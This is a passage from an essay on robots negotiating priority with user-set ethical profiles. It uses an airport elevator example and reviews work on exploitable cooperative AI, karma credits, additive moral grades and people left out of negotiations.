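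*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a more extreme version of the problem. People in the model choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can also take advantage of others. Choosing the restricted AI makes a promise to cooperate credible, so people can cooperate where they otherwise would not have. But selfish people can see the restriction too, and they exploit it. The model assumes that preferences spread when they bring material success, so cooperative people become rarer until hardly anyone wants the restricted AI.

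Cooperative users can avoid this if they can refuse to deal with people who use the unrestricted AI, although Ao and Wu show that refusal doesn't always work. Alice's robot is less exposed because it yields only to claims that outweigh hers. But it can't refuse to deal with another robot when both are waiting for the same elevator.

Another remedy is to reward people for waiting. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, with 400 online participants in groups of 20. Over 50 rounds, participants met in random pairs and competed for a resource that was worth more to them in some rounds than in others. They bid credits that they couldn't buy or trade. The higher bidder won the resource and gave up credits, which were shared among the whole group, so people who let others win had more to bid later. About 90% of participants did better than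 they would have if chance had decided each round, and most of the others had stopped bidding actively.

Credits would compensate generous owners and discourage invented emergencies, since each one would use up credits. They would work better for neighbours who share an elevator every day than for passengers who meet once. They also give everyone the same budget, so a person in constant pain would soon run out, while a healthy person could save hers for the few mornings when she is late.

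The airport could instead require everybody to give way to verified emergencies, much as a mandatory setting would fix how all cars behave in a collision. Owners could then use their profiles to give way more often than the rule requires, but not less. This would limit how far selfish owners could exploit generous ones without preventing Alice from being kind.

### Adding up grades

Suppose the first Alice, the athlete, has recovered from her injury but is about to miss her flight. Her emergency scores 5 on her own grades. An elderly, injured passenger also scores 5, so Alice's robot refuses to yield. If that passenger has a cat, his total rises to 7 and her robot yields. Alice probably didn't mean for a cat to decide whether her robot yields when she gave people with pets a 2.

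The calculation assumes that moral reasons can be added together, which Shelly Kagan disputes. It also treats the grades as exact quantities, although a user who chooses a number from 1 to 5 may mean only that one need matters more than another. Counting a person's conditions favours people whose troubles happen to be on the designer's list, and it can include overlapping troubles twice.

Memon and colleagues describe their method as one possible way of encoding ethical preferences, not the best. They also say it follows utilitarian ethics, which is a stretch. A utilitarian would ask how much each person loses by waiting, but Alice's 5 for emergencies is the same whether Bob would miss his flight or only have to hurry.

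The 2023 sketch ranked a person's principles instead of adding grades. In one version, a machine would violate an important principle only after it had violated all the less important ones. That would stop the cat from outweighing a missed flight, but several moderate needs together could never outweigh one serious one, which is also hard to accept.

Three of the RobEthiChor researchers and a colleague have since taken up the problem in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that ethical values often can't be measured on a common scale, and that machines should negotiate over them without reducing them to a single score. It proposes a research agenda but doesn't yet offer a method.

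### People without a robot

A woman on crutches who has no robot is waiting for the same elevator. Alice's and Bob's robots can reach an agreement without considering her. RobEthiChor handles only two robots at a time, and Memon and colleagues leave larger negotiations to future work. Reichert and colleagues' robot can in principle compare more than two people, but only if they are registered customers with profiles. The stranded motorist has the same problem if his broken-down car can't send an offer.

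Autili and colleagues recognise that who takes part in a negotiation affects whether it is legitimate. They ask how machines should account for people who are affected but can't participate, and leave the question open.

Alice's profile already contains part of an answer, since it gives injured people a 3. Her robot could apply that grade to the woman on crutches as soon as its camera detects her, without waiting for an offer. This would help people with visible needs but not someone with a weak heart, so the robot should also ask the people at the door whether any of them needs to go first.
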